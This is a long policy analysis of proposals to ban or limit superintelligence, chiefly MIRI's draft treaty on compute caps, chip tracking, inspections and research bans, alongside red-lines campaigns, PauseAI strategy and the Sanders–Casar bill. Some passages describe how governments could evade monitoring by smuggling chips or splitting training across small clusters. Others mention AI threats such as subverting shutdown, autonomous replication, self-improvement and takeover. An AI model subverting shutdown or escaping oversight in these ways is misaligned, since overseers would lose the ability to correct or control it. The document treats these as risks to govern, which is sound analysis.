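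The October 2025 statement doesn't say how a ban would be enforced, so the objections are easier to judge against a specific enforcement plan. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with rules modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is far more detailed.

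Several texts about the MIRI draft describe the same proposal. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented a version in August 2025 with 16 articles, which required monitoring of any cluster of more than about eight advanced AI chips. The November version has 15 articles and raises the threshold to 16 chips. The paper in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) conference is a shorter account of the November text, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the November numbers. *Article II*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same definition of superintelligence. The agreement between these texts is therefore not independent evidence that the plan would work.

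### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the draft's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to count the operations used in training, which avoids the argument between Ball and Tegmark over definitions.

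The draft would let developers train freely up to 10²² operations, which takes 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a week. It would require permission between 10²² and 10²⁴ and prohibit training beyond 10²⁴. It would limit further training of an existing model to 10²³. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can try to stop people from greatly improving them.

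Before a training run that needs permission, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing at the site, after checking that the code uses only methods on an approved list. During training the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. It could also authorise exceptions, some above the 10²⁴ limit, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

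These rules also cover developers much smaller than the leading laboratories. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a general model on 32 H100s for a week would need approval from both US and Chinese officials.

### Counting the chips

Governments can enforce a limit on operations only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would register its clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could report chips as scrap and repair them elsewhere.

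The owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring, but the owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes a machine needed to produce them. Scher guesses that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy any.

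Inspectors at a declared site would have to distinguish training from inference, which is the running of a finished model. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data during training, so slow connections between groups of chips would allow inference but make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. Chips that securely reported their own use would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues estimate that they would take two to five years to develop if they must resist tampering by a government. If inspectors could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

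### Policing research

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build more capable models within the limits. The restrictions cover research on significantly better training methods for general AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient chips or new ways to make them. Countries would have to prevent people from funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited parts of this research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

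Each government would need an agency that knows the relevant researchers and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors inside organisations they consider risky. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, a manageable number, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. In his talk, Scher called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points and was not sure his list of methods would work.

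American courts might also reject the rules. Scher's main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech. Nobody knows whether courts would uphold the same approach for AI research, where most of the relevant knowledge is already in private hands.

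### Inspections and penalties

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Another country could then ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could each refuse inspections on their own territory. Each could also block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. To compensate, the draft gives both governments everything the technical body learns and relies on them to spy on each other. It also requires members to offer asylum to whistleblowers.

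Each country would set its own penalties for individuals. Scher and colleagues warn that these may need to be severe and mention the prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act. They also suggest in a footnote that governments might treat deliberate work on superintelligence as a crime against humanity. States that broke the ban would face sanctions or the loss of their AI hardware and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

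Any member could strike another country, inside or outside the agreement, on "credible evidence" that it was trying to build superintelligence. The council would review the strike only afterwards. The other members would promise not to retaliate if the strike met the draft's conditions, including limits on its aims. Gathering the chips into known places would make it easier for an attack to "disable" them, in the November draft's wording, or "destroy" them, in the version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. The precedents include the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Two months after the air strikes, Scher said he didn't think anyone yet knew how effective they had been.

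### Who would hold the power?

Ball and Krishnan, who are close to US policy, object that a real ban would need a global body with essentially unchecked power. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Shapira, who hosted a debate between Ball and Tegmark.

The MIRI draft makes their fear more specific. Under the agreement, a government that wanted to silence a computer scientist would have a legal duty to keep track of people in the field, an agency to punish them and a list of forbidden topics that officials can change. Foreign inspectors might interview the scientist, but the draft lets the scientist's own government supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. This would not protect the scientist from misconduct by that government. Similarly, a powerful country could declare a rival's data centre a superintelligence project and bomb it. If the attacker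 sat on the council, it could block any finding against itself.

The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so "essentially unchecked" is not quite right. A critic in France or India might still find the phrase accurate, since their government would have no vote unless the council admitted it. The draft would come closer to joint American and Chinese control of advanced AI than to world government, but some opponents of world government would object to that just as much.

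Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers but think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply to Ball, who treated AI turning against people as fairly unlikely in an interview with 80,000 Hours, because a reliably obedient superintelligence would still concentrate power.

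Their other reply is that governments already have most of these powers. The United States conducts extensive surveillance, controls the export of sensitive technology and stations inspectors in nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses. These examples show that a government can run such a system, but not that it can do so without abuse. The suggested safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and transparency, are reasonable, but the draft develops them much less fully than the inspections.

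Very few individuals own 16 H100s, so a ban would leave most hobbyists unmonitored. Officials would mainly watch data centres, chip factories and some tens of thousands of specialists. This would be intrusive for those people but far short of surveillance of everyone. Monitoring would stay this limited only if training methods did not improve much.

### What could a cheater hide?

A common objection is that a ban would push research elsewhere. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* predicts that a Western ban would leave China unchecked and that criminals would build "black-market versions" from leaked code. This is a fair objection to a ban that only Western countries adopt, but it is much weaker against the MIRI draft, which would begin with an agreement between the United States and China.

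Cheating by the members themselves is a harder problem. Scher fears that the American and Chinese governments might both "siphon a bit off to the side" before inspectors arrived, then set up secret projects with some of their best scientists. One reader of Mowshowitz's post expected a ban to stop only publicly visible AI, at least until secret military work came to light.

The usual reply is that advanced training needs a few large, visible sites. The table gives figures from Scher and colleagues for checking this claim. The electricity figures are based on their estimate of 700 watts per H100, about as much as an average American home uses, and exclude cooling.

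| H100s in the cluster | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Planned date for registration | How easily authorities could find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably easy for intelligence services |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Day 100 | Quite difficult below this size |
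| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Year 2 | Challenging |

The reply is right about the largest runs. At these speeds, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 H100s nearly four months. Satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat of such a site, and inspectors could visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants to check for hidden data centres.

It is much less reassuring about runs near the treaty's own limit, which 1,000 chips could pass in 12 days. The planned dates account for this by having authorities register each size of cluster at about the time it could first reach the limit, except for the very largest sites, which follow a different schedule. But the agreement's text allows only 120 days to register all clusters above 16 chips, while the estimate in an appendix is two years for the smallest. If the appendix is right, every large country would be in breach for more than a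 year, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether a government was slow or dishonest.

Smuggling makes chips even harder to count. When Scher and colleagues wrote their paper, they thought smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A tenth of the lower estimate, 10,000 chips, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under four months if gathered in one place. Scher and colleagues are fairly confident that intelligence services could locate a site of about that size or larger, but less confident about smaller ones.

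A cheater could also split the work between sites. If splitting lost no efficiency, twenty clusters of 16 chips could together perform 10²⁵ operations in about a year, with chips worth some $10 million in total at 2025 prices. None would be large enough to need registration, though linking them would be illegal. Present methods lose much efficiency because the sites must keep exchanging data over slow connections. The draft forbids research on distributed training because it could reduce that loss.

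These estimates come from the people who designed the treaty. The designers seem candid, since several of the estimates count against their plan. But the estimates are not the results of a trial, and Scher and colleagues themselves want governments to fund pilot inspections. In 2025 they judged that large secret government data centres probably did not exist yet, but expected this to change as states saw what superintelligence could do for them.

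The danger from a small hidden project depends more on what it could build than on whether it could break the limit. With today's methods, a secret training run of 10²⁵ operations would produce a model about the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That would be illegal but not very dangerous. Hidden projects become a serious threat when somebody finds much better methods.

Developments in 2026 weakened the plan by Scher and colleagues. It assumed that existing models, as of August 2025, were not obviously able to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could let companies run them and concentrate on training. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up undercuts that assumption. Inspectors enforcing a ban agreed now would have to check that nobody was using existing models for forbidden research, which Scher had described as much harder. If such checks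 were as expensive as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, they would raise computing costs by about a fifth.

Scher argues that cheating would be pointless because nobody can really possess a misaligned superintelligence, which would kill its builders along with everyone else. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain from a secret lead, but one that shared Ball's view of the danger would see a decisive military and economic advantage, which the ban would increase by stopping its rivals. So the treaty depends on the leading governments believing the reason for it as well as signing it.

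### A cap that loosens by itself

Even if nobody cheated, a fixed limit on operations would restrict developers less each year as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, which would let developers match a model's capability with 27 times fewer operations after three years. A lawful run of 10²⁴ operations would then produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is above the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill.

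In the table's slow case, pre-training efficiency doubles every 14.3 months, and in the fast case, every 4.5 months. These are the two ends of Epoch AI's range. The last column shows how far governments would have to lower the limit to keep models at their original level.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after three years | What 10²⁴ operations would then match | Limit needed after three years |
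|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow) | 5.7 times | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 27 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6.3 times (fast) | 256 times | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²¹ |

In the fast case, the limit on training would have to fall below the level at which developers now need permission, and the limit on unregistered clusters would have to shrink too. At a threefold gain each year, the 16 H100s would become about six-tenths of one chip, or roughly two to six home computers by MIRI's comparison of an H100 with consumer hardware. The surveillance objection would then apply to ordinary households. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think they should not try.

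Progress may also be uneven. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is thought to have cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery could make a hidden cluster dangerous with little warning.

The designers' main answer is to ban the research that produces the gains. If the ban cut the yearly gain from threefold to 25%, the limit would permit only about twice as much after three years. The designers insist on the ban, the most controversial part of their plan, because governments would otherwise have to police millions of computers later, which would be more intrusive than policing thousands of researchers now. But the ban is also the plan's hardest rule to verify.

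The other answer is to lower the limits. The technical body would test the medium-sized models it had approved to see how capable a model trained with a given number of operations could now be. In an emergency, its head could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore keep the old limits in place, which would in effect loosen them as training became more efficient.

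### Which problems would strict red lines share?

Red lines on use avoid most of these problems. A rule against giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons applies to a few military organisations, and enforcing it doesn't require counting chips in universities. Checking compliance would still be difficult, because no army wants foreigners examining its command systems.

Strict red lines on behaviour share more of a ban's problems. The Beijing version, which puts the burden of proof on developers, works only if regulators know who the developers are. If its thresholds for registering models and training runs are measured in computing operations, they loosen at the same rate as the ban's limit. A red line against AI improving itself without human approval also requires inspectors to see how companies use AI internally, which is the part of the ban that became harder to verify in 2026.

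One advantage of a red line is that it concerns what a system can do, so it doesn't weaken as methods improve, even if the registration threshold does. Cheating would also be less rewarding, because lawful developers would keep advancing and a secret project would have to outpace them.

Most red lines don't restrict research on better AI methods. If developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation, more groups could build systems close to a forbidden ability, and inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters. Strict red lines could therefore start with much less surveillance than the MIRI draft and end up needing more. For instance, a red line against helping novices make pathogens would eventually have to apply to anyone who could train a capable model at home.

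In the short run, red lines and a ban need the same groundwork. MIRI's suggested route to a ban begins with the United States and China jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, which is a red line on use. Each country would then track its own chips and tell the other about major training runs. They would start negotiating enforceable training limits only after that.

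## How do proponents of red lines answer the demand for a ban?

Some proponents of red lines see them as a first step that governments can tighten later, or as the most that rival states will sign today. Others would make a ban on superintelligence one of the red lines, and still others think a ban is unwarranted or could not work. Proponents rarely answer the demand for a ban by defending superintelligence. Segerie, who initiated the Global Call, has backed a ban in principle while defending red lines as the practical place to start.

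### Starting with what rivals will sign

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They reason that even rival governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. In a comment that he probably wrote before the launch, Segerie cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers supported during the Cold War. He added that research institutes and think tanks widely endorsed red lines and that most AI companies had accepted the principle at Seoul. He conceded that the lines proposed so far were "largely vague" and that nobody could implement them yet.

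The UN Security Council's debate in September 2025 supports part of this argument. In the extracts that Segerie published, China and France opposed lethal weapons that work without human control. The United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI, but President Trump offered to build an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. So rivals can agree about some uses of AI and about weapons they have already prohibited. These speeches are not evidence that any of them would accept a limit on AI's capabilities, which is what supporters of a ban want.

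Red lines also cover harm that people already suffer, which brings in allies that a ban on superintelligence would probably not attract. The signatories of the Global Call include ChildSafeNet, the CyberPeace Institute, the International Network Against Cyber Hate and the head of Reporters Without Borders. Red lines on present uses can also hold under pressure. The organisers cite Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the company refused to drop either limit. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their companies to keep the same limits.

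Segerie also told habryka that "the call was the first step" and that finding the best red lines was the second. A reader of the launch post regretted that the call didn't mention extinction but supported it as a step in the right direction.

It is uncertain whether governments would take the later steps, and the record of earlier treaties is mixed. The parties to the ozone treaty of 1985, which Finke takes as a model, agreed on specific limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol and then tightened them repeatedly. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped the superpowers from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which had frightened the public, but they continued testing underground for more than 25 years. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force.

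AI looks more like atmospheric nuclear testing than ozone depletion. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the substances that damaged the ozone layer, but a company that wants the most capable AI model has no substitute for it. A red line on the most visible misuse of AI could calm the public, as the end of atmospheric testing did, while leaving development untouched. Even if red lines were tightened as quickly as the ozone treaty was, that would take two years. AI ability would double six times in that period at the recent rate of once every four months.

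Supporters of a ban have less reason to object to starting with a red line on use, because MIRI's suggested route to a ban also starts with one. The two sides disagree about whether the next steps would come soon enough, and whether campaigners should say from the start that the goal is a ban.

### Putting a ban on the list

A ban on superintelligence can itself be a red line, because a red line is a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit. Segerie has treated it as one, although he made his comments in different arguments and did not always mean the same thing.

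An undated comment, written after Meta released its Llama 3 models in 2024, concerns ways to limit dangerous models. Segerie thought that policymakers would never take up perplexity as a measure, and that a limit on training compute came too late because Llama 3 was already public. The only policy he could see was a red line at full autonomous replication and adaptation, the point at which an AI could copy itself, survive and adapt without human help. He wrote that people would have to "pray" that the gap between this point and an AI takeover was wide enough, though he believed it was. In another undated comment he was gloomier, expecting AI to pass autonomous replication soon and seeing "almost no remaining clear red lines". (He was wrong about perplexity in one respect, since OpenAI proposed thresholds based on it in November 2026.)

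Segerie's strongest endorsement of a ban came in the spring of 2025, some months before the Global Call. He was replying to *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a LessWrong post that Benjamin Schmidt, who now co-leads PauseAI's German chapter, helped write. Segerie wrote that "the good Schelling point is a treaty of non-development of superintelligence". A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without much negotiation because it stands out. He called the treaty "the only reasonable option", but he was comparing it with a decisive act by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google alone, which he considered undemocratic and probably infeasible. He wasn't comparing it with red lines, and in the same comment he praised the EU's AI Act and the Seoul commitments as progress.

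Segerie listed the "more aggressive red lines" in an argument with habryka, after the Security Council debate in late September 2025 and no later than 26 October. Habryka had complained that the campaign's examples were not specific, and Segerie answered with stricter ones. One would prohibit developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be "done safely and controllably". This condition is almost identical to the first one in the October statement, but Segerie attributed the sentence to a letter from the Vatican. He offered it as an example of a possible red line, and the campaign did not adopt it.

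In the same exchange he denied that a ban would be easier to define than other red lines. He called superintelligence "very blurry" and thought it quite likely that developers would reach it gradually, with no moment when everyone could see that they had crossed a line. Somebody would have to create a threshold for the ban, just as they would for a red line on self-replication. This is a good answer to people who prefer a ban because they think it is clearer, but it doesn't address the complaint that red lines take effect too late.

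A reader of the launch post suggested one such threshold. Regulators could measure how well AI agents handle long real-world tasks, such as running a small business or managing a software project, and draw the line at a dangerous level of ability. This threshold would be easier to apply than a definition of superintelligence, and it could be set well below superintelligence. It would work only if the tests kept up with the models, which METR's tests had trouble doing in 2026.

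Including a ban also conflicts with the argument from breadth. If red lines are whatever rivals can already agree on, a ban qualifies only after the United States and China accept it, and persuading them is the difficulty. Negotiators looking for common ground would probably drop it first. The FAQ's ten examples do not include a ban, so a government could accept all ten without deciding whether anybody may build superintelligence.

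### Doubts about the ban itself

Some signatories of the Global Call have views that would make a ban seem pointless or wrong. One is Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at the Sorbonne. The title of her November 2025 interview with DirectIndustry quotes her opinion: *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing*. On that view, a ban would mean taking the companies' boasts at face value, and it would distract regulators from the products people use now.

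But the text that Devillers signed warns that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities". She may have signed because of its other concerns, such as disinformation and the manipulation of children. A supporter of a ban can also reply that if superintelligence is only marketing, forbidding it would restrict no one. That is true of a ban that takes effect only close to superintelligence, but MIRI's limits on training would restrict many ordinary developers whether or not superintelligence was possible.

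OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the Global Call while working for a company that intends to build superintelligence and has proposed a series of thresholds for getting there. For someone in his position, red lines are conditions to meet while developing superintelligence, whereas a ban would stop development until others agreed to let it resume.

Another common objection is that a ban is unworkable. A commentary by The CRL accepts that the danger is real but calls an enforceable global prohibition "almost impossible right now". It also calls the word "superintelligence" sensational, while crediting the Future of Life Institute with bringing the risk to a wider public. The objection is reasonable against a ban next year, but weaker when it comes from supporters of strict red lines on behaviour, because enforcing those red lines would also require inspectors to know about training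 runs and the internal use of AI.

### Who signed both

People who signed both the Global Call and the October statement include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Mary Robinson, Stephen Fry and Daniel Kokotajlo. Max Tegmark signed the Global Call, and a month later the institute he leads published the October statement. He argued for the statement on the radio in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). PauseAI and the AI company Conjecture signed the Global Call as organisations. Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour has publicised ControlAI's lobbying about extinction.

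The overlap is probably larger than six, but it is hard to say who refused to sign the October statement. Someone missing from its list may have objected to the ban or never heard of the statement, and people seldom explain why they did not sign something. The Global Call's signatories also include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. Working for an AI company does not show that someone refused, since some researchers at the leading companies signed the October statement.

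None of the people confirmed to have signed both texts has called superintelligence a marketing term. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Kokotajlo all work on AI or used to, and have warned publicly about losing control of it. They see both texts as addressing the same danger, so they have little reason to sign only one.

Some pause advocates also support red lines. According to da Rui and Fournes, PauseAI's German chapter wrote a public statement asking the German government to support them, and 152 professors signed it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to lead its work on the AI Act, had signed the Global Call. Da Rui and Fournes report that at a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, he suggested extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional restrictions on development above capability thresholds. This is some evidence that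 supporters of red lines will consider stricter rules, although the report comes from the campaign that organised the conference.

### One demand or several?

PauseAI's case for leading with the stronger demand is mostly about how movements work. Da Rui and Fournes write that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand", and they chose the pause because it is simple and would buy time. They call it "an instrument, not our end goal" and would back a better instrument if one appeared. They also claim that the public following they are building would help any serious safety policy, which would include red lines.

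They divide the work according to Bill Moyer's model of how social movements succeed. Moyer thought a lasting movement needs ordinary citizens who treat the concern as normal, organisers who mobilise them, reformers who work inside institutions and rebels who force the subject onto the agenda. A movement tends to stall if one of these roles is missing or crowds out the others. PauseAI sees itself as the organiser and leaves most policy drafting to groups such as ControlAI and MIRI. On this model, the Global Call's meetings with diplomats and PauseAI's marches are different jobs in one movement, even though the two groups make different demands.

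Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI and used to work in finance, also explains why politicians who are privately worried stay silent. Fund managers keep their clients when they lose money along with everyone else, but not when they lose it alone. A politician who warns about AI before it is respectable similarly risks being wrong alone. This argument for a visible public movement supports the Global Call's method just as well, because the signatures of eleven former heads of state and ministers make it safer for a serving minister to say something similar.

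The Global Call's supporters worry instead about demanding too much at the outset. One reader of the launch post thought offering to decide on the risks together was a better signal than "ban AGI" (human-level AI), which officials might hear as an order to be quiet and listen. The same reader was wary of a large public movement because it might become hard to control.

Evidence from lobbying suggests that advocates can warn frankly about AI without making the strongest demand. According to the LessWrong post to which Segerie replied in 2025, ControlAI wrote to British MPs and peers without any introduction, got 60 meetings, and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement about the risk of extinction. This shows that politicians will publicly acknowledge the danger. Because the statement does not call for a ban, it is much weaker evidence that they would have signed a call for prohibition.

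Sociologists have studied how the radical and moderate wings of a movement affect each other. Herbert Haines found that moderate civil rights organisations in the United States received more money from outside donors as radical groups became prominent in the 1960s. In online experiments that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022, a radical faction also increased support for the moderate one. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this gain, but a more radical agenda did not.

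This is only modest encouragement for the AI campaigns. PauseAI rejects violence and holds lawful marches, so the groups that want a ban differ from the Global Call mainly in their agenda, and differences in agenda had no clear effect in the experiments. However, one reader of the launch post expected Yudkowsky and Soares's book to make policymakers more open to red lines. That may be right, since a book by known researchers can change opinion in ways an online experiment does not capture.

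The research also measures how radicals affect moderates, while supporters of a ban need to know whether a moderate victory brings a ban closer. The test ban treaty suggests that a partial agreement can use up the public's attention, but the ozone treaty suggests that it can create the institutions through which governments later agree to more. The outcome probably depends on whether the agreement commits its parties to further steps by set dates or leaves them free to treat the subject as settled.

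By the summer of 2026 Segerie had moved towards PauseAI's view of strategy, though not its demand. He wanted AI safety groups to agree on one request, whether for particular red lines, an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency or something else, and he thought the choice might matter less than the unity. His model was the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, which got hundreds of organisations to ask for the same thing. By his count, more than 200 of the 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance called for red lines, about one in eight, which is a respectable base for a common demand but far from unity.

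### The calls to pace AI

Calls to "pace" AI development, which became prominent in 2026, fall between red lines and a ban. The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks only for the tools to slow advanced AI. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first, because it could do that alone. The table compares what each demand would still let developers do.

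| Demand | More capable AI in the meantime | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Allowed until a system or its user crosses a line | Depends on how states word the lines on self-improvement and shutdown |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Allowed; governments gain the means to slow it | Left open |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Allowed at a slower pace, subject to safety thresholds | Not forbidden |
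| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Allowed short of superintelligence | Forbidden until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| PauseAI | Forbidden for general-purpose AI | Forbidden until people know how to control it |

Slower AI progress would help red lines most, because it reduces how far ability can grow past a trigger while governments respond. If ability doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow 2.8-fold during a twelve-month response instead of eightfold. A regulator could then use a much smaller safety buffer, and the tests would have more time to catch up with the models. Drafting the lines would also become less urgent, which matters to a campaign with a deadline at the end of 2026.

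Governments need the same tools to slow AI as to stop it, including ways to track chips and verify what companies train, so supporters of a ban can sign the employees' letter without giving anything up. In June 2026, da Rui and Fournes were already quoting Anthropic's statement that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" as a sign that opinion was moving their way.

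Amodei's proposals are harder for advocates of a ban to accept, because he treats a slower race as a substitute for a stop. Miotti's objection to slowing down is strongest for people who think no amount of extra time would make superintelligence safe. Someone who thinks a few years of research might be enough has reason to support slowing down now and to keep asking for a ban in case the research fails.

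## Which lawmakers have taken up a ban on superintelligence?

In September 2026, lawmakers in both the US Congress and the UK Parliament introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Neither bill has become law. President Trump opposes restraints on AI, and the British government has declined to back a ban. Many more politicians have signed campaign statements about superintelligence or spoken about it in debates, but the statements have no legal force and most of the debates could not end in a vote. The two bills give the best idea so far of what a ban would mean in practice, because their sponsors had to write down what they would forbid.

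### The American bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, and reported that OpenAI released Astra the same day.

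The two men did not introduce the bill until 23 September. Between its announcement and its introduction, Perrigo (2026) wrote in TIME's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in both countries sought a ban. The American bill was the one Sanders had announced, which TIME expected him to introduce in the coming weeks, according to Pinsent Masons. Some reports, including MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, wrongly date its introduction to 3 September.

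Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence during those three weeks. Their earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system already on sale could arguably have met that definition. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance across "most domains", according to the sponsors' press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity.

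The newer wording is narrower, but it still doesn't specify which humans the system has to beat. A developer might soon reach the line, or might already have passed it, if the comparison is with an average adult, but the line is much further away if the comparison is with the best expert in each domain. The October 2025 statement avoids this ambiguity by comparing AI with "all humans". Under the bill, a regulator or a court might have to choose the comparison, which could decide whether the ban applied to a company's current products.

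The ban would apply to anyone who develops, deploys, acquires or distributes a superintelligence, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. It would be permanent, with no condition for lifting it, unlike the ban proposed in the October statement.

### The pause and the limits on behaviour

The pause would affect companies sooner than the ban. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* puts the pause's threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. PauseAI proposes the same limit, and either proposal would stop every leading American developer from training its next general model. Work could resume once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written its safety rules.

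Congress approved the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and it opened only months later, in March, largely by taking over 22 existing agencies. A department for AI would instead have to hire scarce experts and then write rules that companies could challenge in court. Even a one-year pause would be more than eight times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model. Members of Congress who wanted a longer pause could refuse to fund the department or confirm its secretary, so the "temporary" pause has no fixed end.

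After the pause, companies would need federal authorisation to develop advanced models and approval before deploying them. This would put the burden of proof on developers, as the Beijing scientists proposed in 2024.

The bill also, in effect, sets red lines on behaviour. The department would monitor advanced systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. The sponsors' examples are subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Casar added that the bill would immediately halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons, and the capacity of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans". These four subjects nearly match those of the four behaviour lines in the Global Call's list of examples. The bill would also cover models before release, which the campaign's example on cyberattacks does not clearly do.

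Sanders and Casar have therefore combined the two approaches. The ban would apply only to superintelligence, while the limits on behaviour would restrict much weaker systems that can already do harm. This answers the objection that a ban on superintelligence would have done nothing about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But the combined approach also has the difficulties of red lines. A model that can test a client's network for weaknesses has the skills to attack a stranger's network without permission, and nobody can remove one ability without the other. The department would have to choose between removing most hacking ability, which would also hurt defenders, and accepting a model that merely refuses forbidden requests.

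The limit on AI research is also hard to interpret. By METR's estimate, AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, but people still worked on every model. The limit would not apply to Anthropic if "instead of humans" means with no people at all, but the company may already have crossed it if the phrase means that AI does most of the work.

Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, these sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers and to people outside companies who violate the law recklessly. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains is a court order to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. It could also lose the intellectual property involved.

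Because recklessness would be enough to convict, an executive could not escape punishment by saying that nobody intended to build a superintelligence. A jury would have to decide whether the executive had ignored an obvious risk, and both sides could call eminent witnesses because experts disagree so widely about that risk. The threat of prosecution might still deter executives without a conviction, since few would want to be the test case.

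The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This makes sense if inspectors find the system early, before anyone has connected it to the internet. It would help little in the disaster that supporters of the ban fear most, in which the system can prevent its own destruction. The ban therefore depends mainly on the earlier controls, such as the pause and the monitoring.

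### What can happen in Congress

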